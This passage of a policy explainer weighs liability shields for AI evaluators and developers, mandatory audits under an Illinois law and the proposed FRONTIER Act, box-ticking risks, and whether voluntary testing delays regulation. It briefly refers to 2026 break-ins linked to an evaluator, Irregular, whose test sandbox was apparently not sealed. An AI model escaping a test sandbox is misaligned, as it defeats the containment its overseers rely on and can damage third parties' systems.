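The argument against this protection is that an evaluator with little to lose may be less careful. The protection is strongest in the disasters that verification is supposed to prevent, and it would cover an evaluator that negligently missed an obvious danger. The threat of losing a licence restores some of the incentive to be careful, but only if the department investigates and acts. Victims also get nothing from a revoked licence, and the developer may be unable to pay for all the damage.

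The protection would not have helped Irregular with the 2026 break-ins. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so an evaluator whose test damaged one company's database would still face an ordinary claim. This makes the immunity less objectionable, because evaluators would keep a financial reason to seal their sandboxes. But it would be fairer to require reasonable care in return. For example, the bill could limit a negligent evaluator's liability to the amount it can insure, instead of excusing negligence.

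Other proposals would protect the developer. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury and property claims if a private body had certified their model. Supporters of this kind of exchange argue that it encourages developers to accept outside checks without a mandate and gives courts a known standard of care. In June 2026, SB 813's author and a colleague said they were amending their bills to focus on standards for assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

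Shielding the developer from lawsuits is riskier than shielding the evaluator. A certificate that could defeat a large lawsuit would be worth far more than one that only reassured customers, so developers would have more reason to seek out lenient certifiers. Victims would also bear the losses from a certifier's mistake. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving AI labs the "liability exemption" he said they were asking for. The Illinois Act gives no such exemption. Its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that passes an audit can still be sued for negligence. But the Act does not let victims sue for a breach of its own requirements.

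### Do mandates lead to box-ticking?

A mandatory audit can check that a company has the right documents without showing whether its models are safe. The Illinois law is open to this criticism. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how auditors under the law measure each company against the company's own standards. A developer that made vague promises could therefore pass an audit while one that made ambitious promises failed. An auditor could also approve a developer without checking the network of an outside evaluator such as Irregular.

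Defenders can answer that checking a company's promises is still useful. The Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls and describe any significant failure to comply, and the company must publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. Customers and competitors could then see which promises were weak. This may work for a company that cares about its reputation, but it would not set a minimum standard for one that doesn't.

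The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a stronger reply, because its verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing evaluators instead of fixing technical standards in law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues similarly and adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

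However, the bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Under a standard this loose, evaluators may fall back on checking documents. Industry critics worry instead that the rules are too strict, and one quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft's auditing regime "aggressive". Both concerns could prove justified if developers had to produce a great deal of paperwork that revealed little.

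The Gujarat experiment suggests that the terms of a mandate matter more than its existence. Audits there were already compulsory, but the reports became much more accurate only after the researchers changed the conditions under which auditors worked. Illinois requires neither random assignment nor repeat tests. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their verifiers, but the department could order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. If officials used that power regularly, it would be the bill's best protection against superficial assessments.

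### Does voluntary testing delay regulation?

Critics also say that developers support voluntary testing to make legislation seem less necessary. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that companies racing to release products still decide whether their own systems are safe. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that outsiders get access only at a company's discretion, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A developer can cite such arrangements to legislators and remain free to end them.

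The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the White House ordered its voluntary framework in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan released a draft with mandatory audits. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, while the FRONTIER Act was pending and several lawsuits were under way, but it was also responding to the break-ins and to a similar promise from Anthropic. Developers had used outside evaluators for years before these bills, so the threat of regulation cannot be their only reason.

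Developers' positions on particular laws are better evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but according to the Daily Herald, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which mandates audits. A company that wanted only to prevent regulation would not have supported it. But a company might still prefer a mild law to a strict one, and the Illinois audit would require few changes to how leading developers test.

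Anthropic's draft would go beyond the voluntary system by making evaluation mandatory. But Hashim argues that it could prevent stronger rules, because it would override state laws and give the department no power to raise standards later. Anthropic says it was turning its published proposals into legislative language. Its motive can only be inferred, and the critics and the company could both be partly right, because a developer may want some outside checks and also want to limit what the government can do with the results.

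Voluntary testing has also helped legislators write laws. The disclosure rules in California and Illinois resemble what developers were already publishing, and the FRONTIER Act relies on a field of evaluators that grew through voluntary contracts. Laws based on existing practice risk making its weaknesses the legal standard, such as letting developers choose who tests them. Both federal bills would override the state rules on frontier AI safety, including the Illinois audits, possibly before the first audit takes place. States could then no longer try stricter terms, and any improvement would have to come from Congress, the Commerce Department (if the law gave it that power), or contracts between developers and evaluators.
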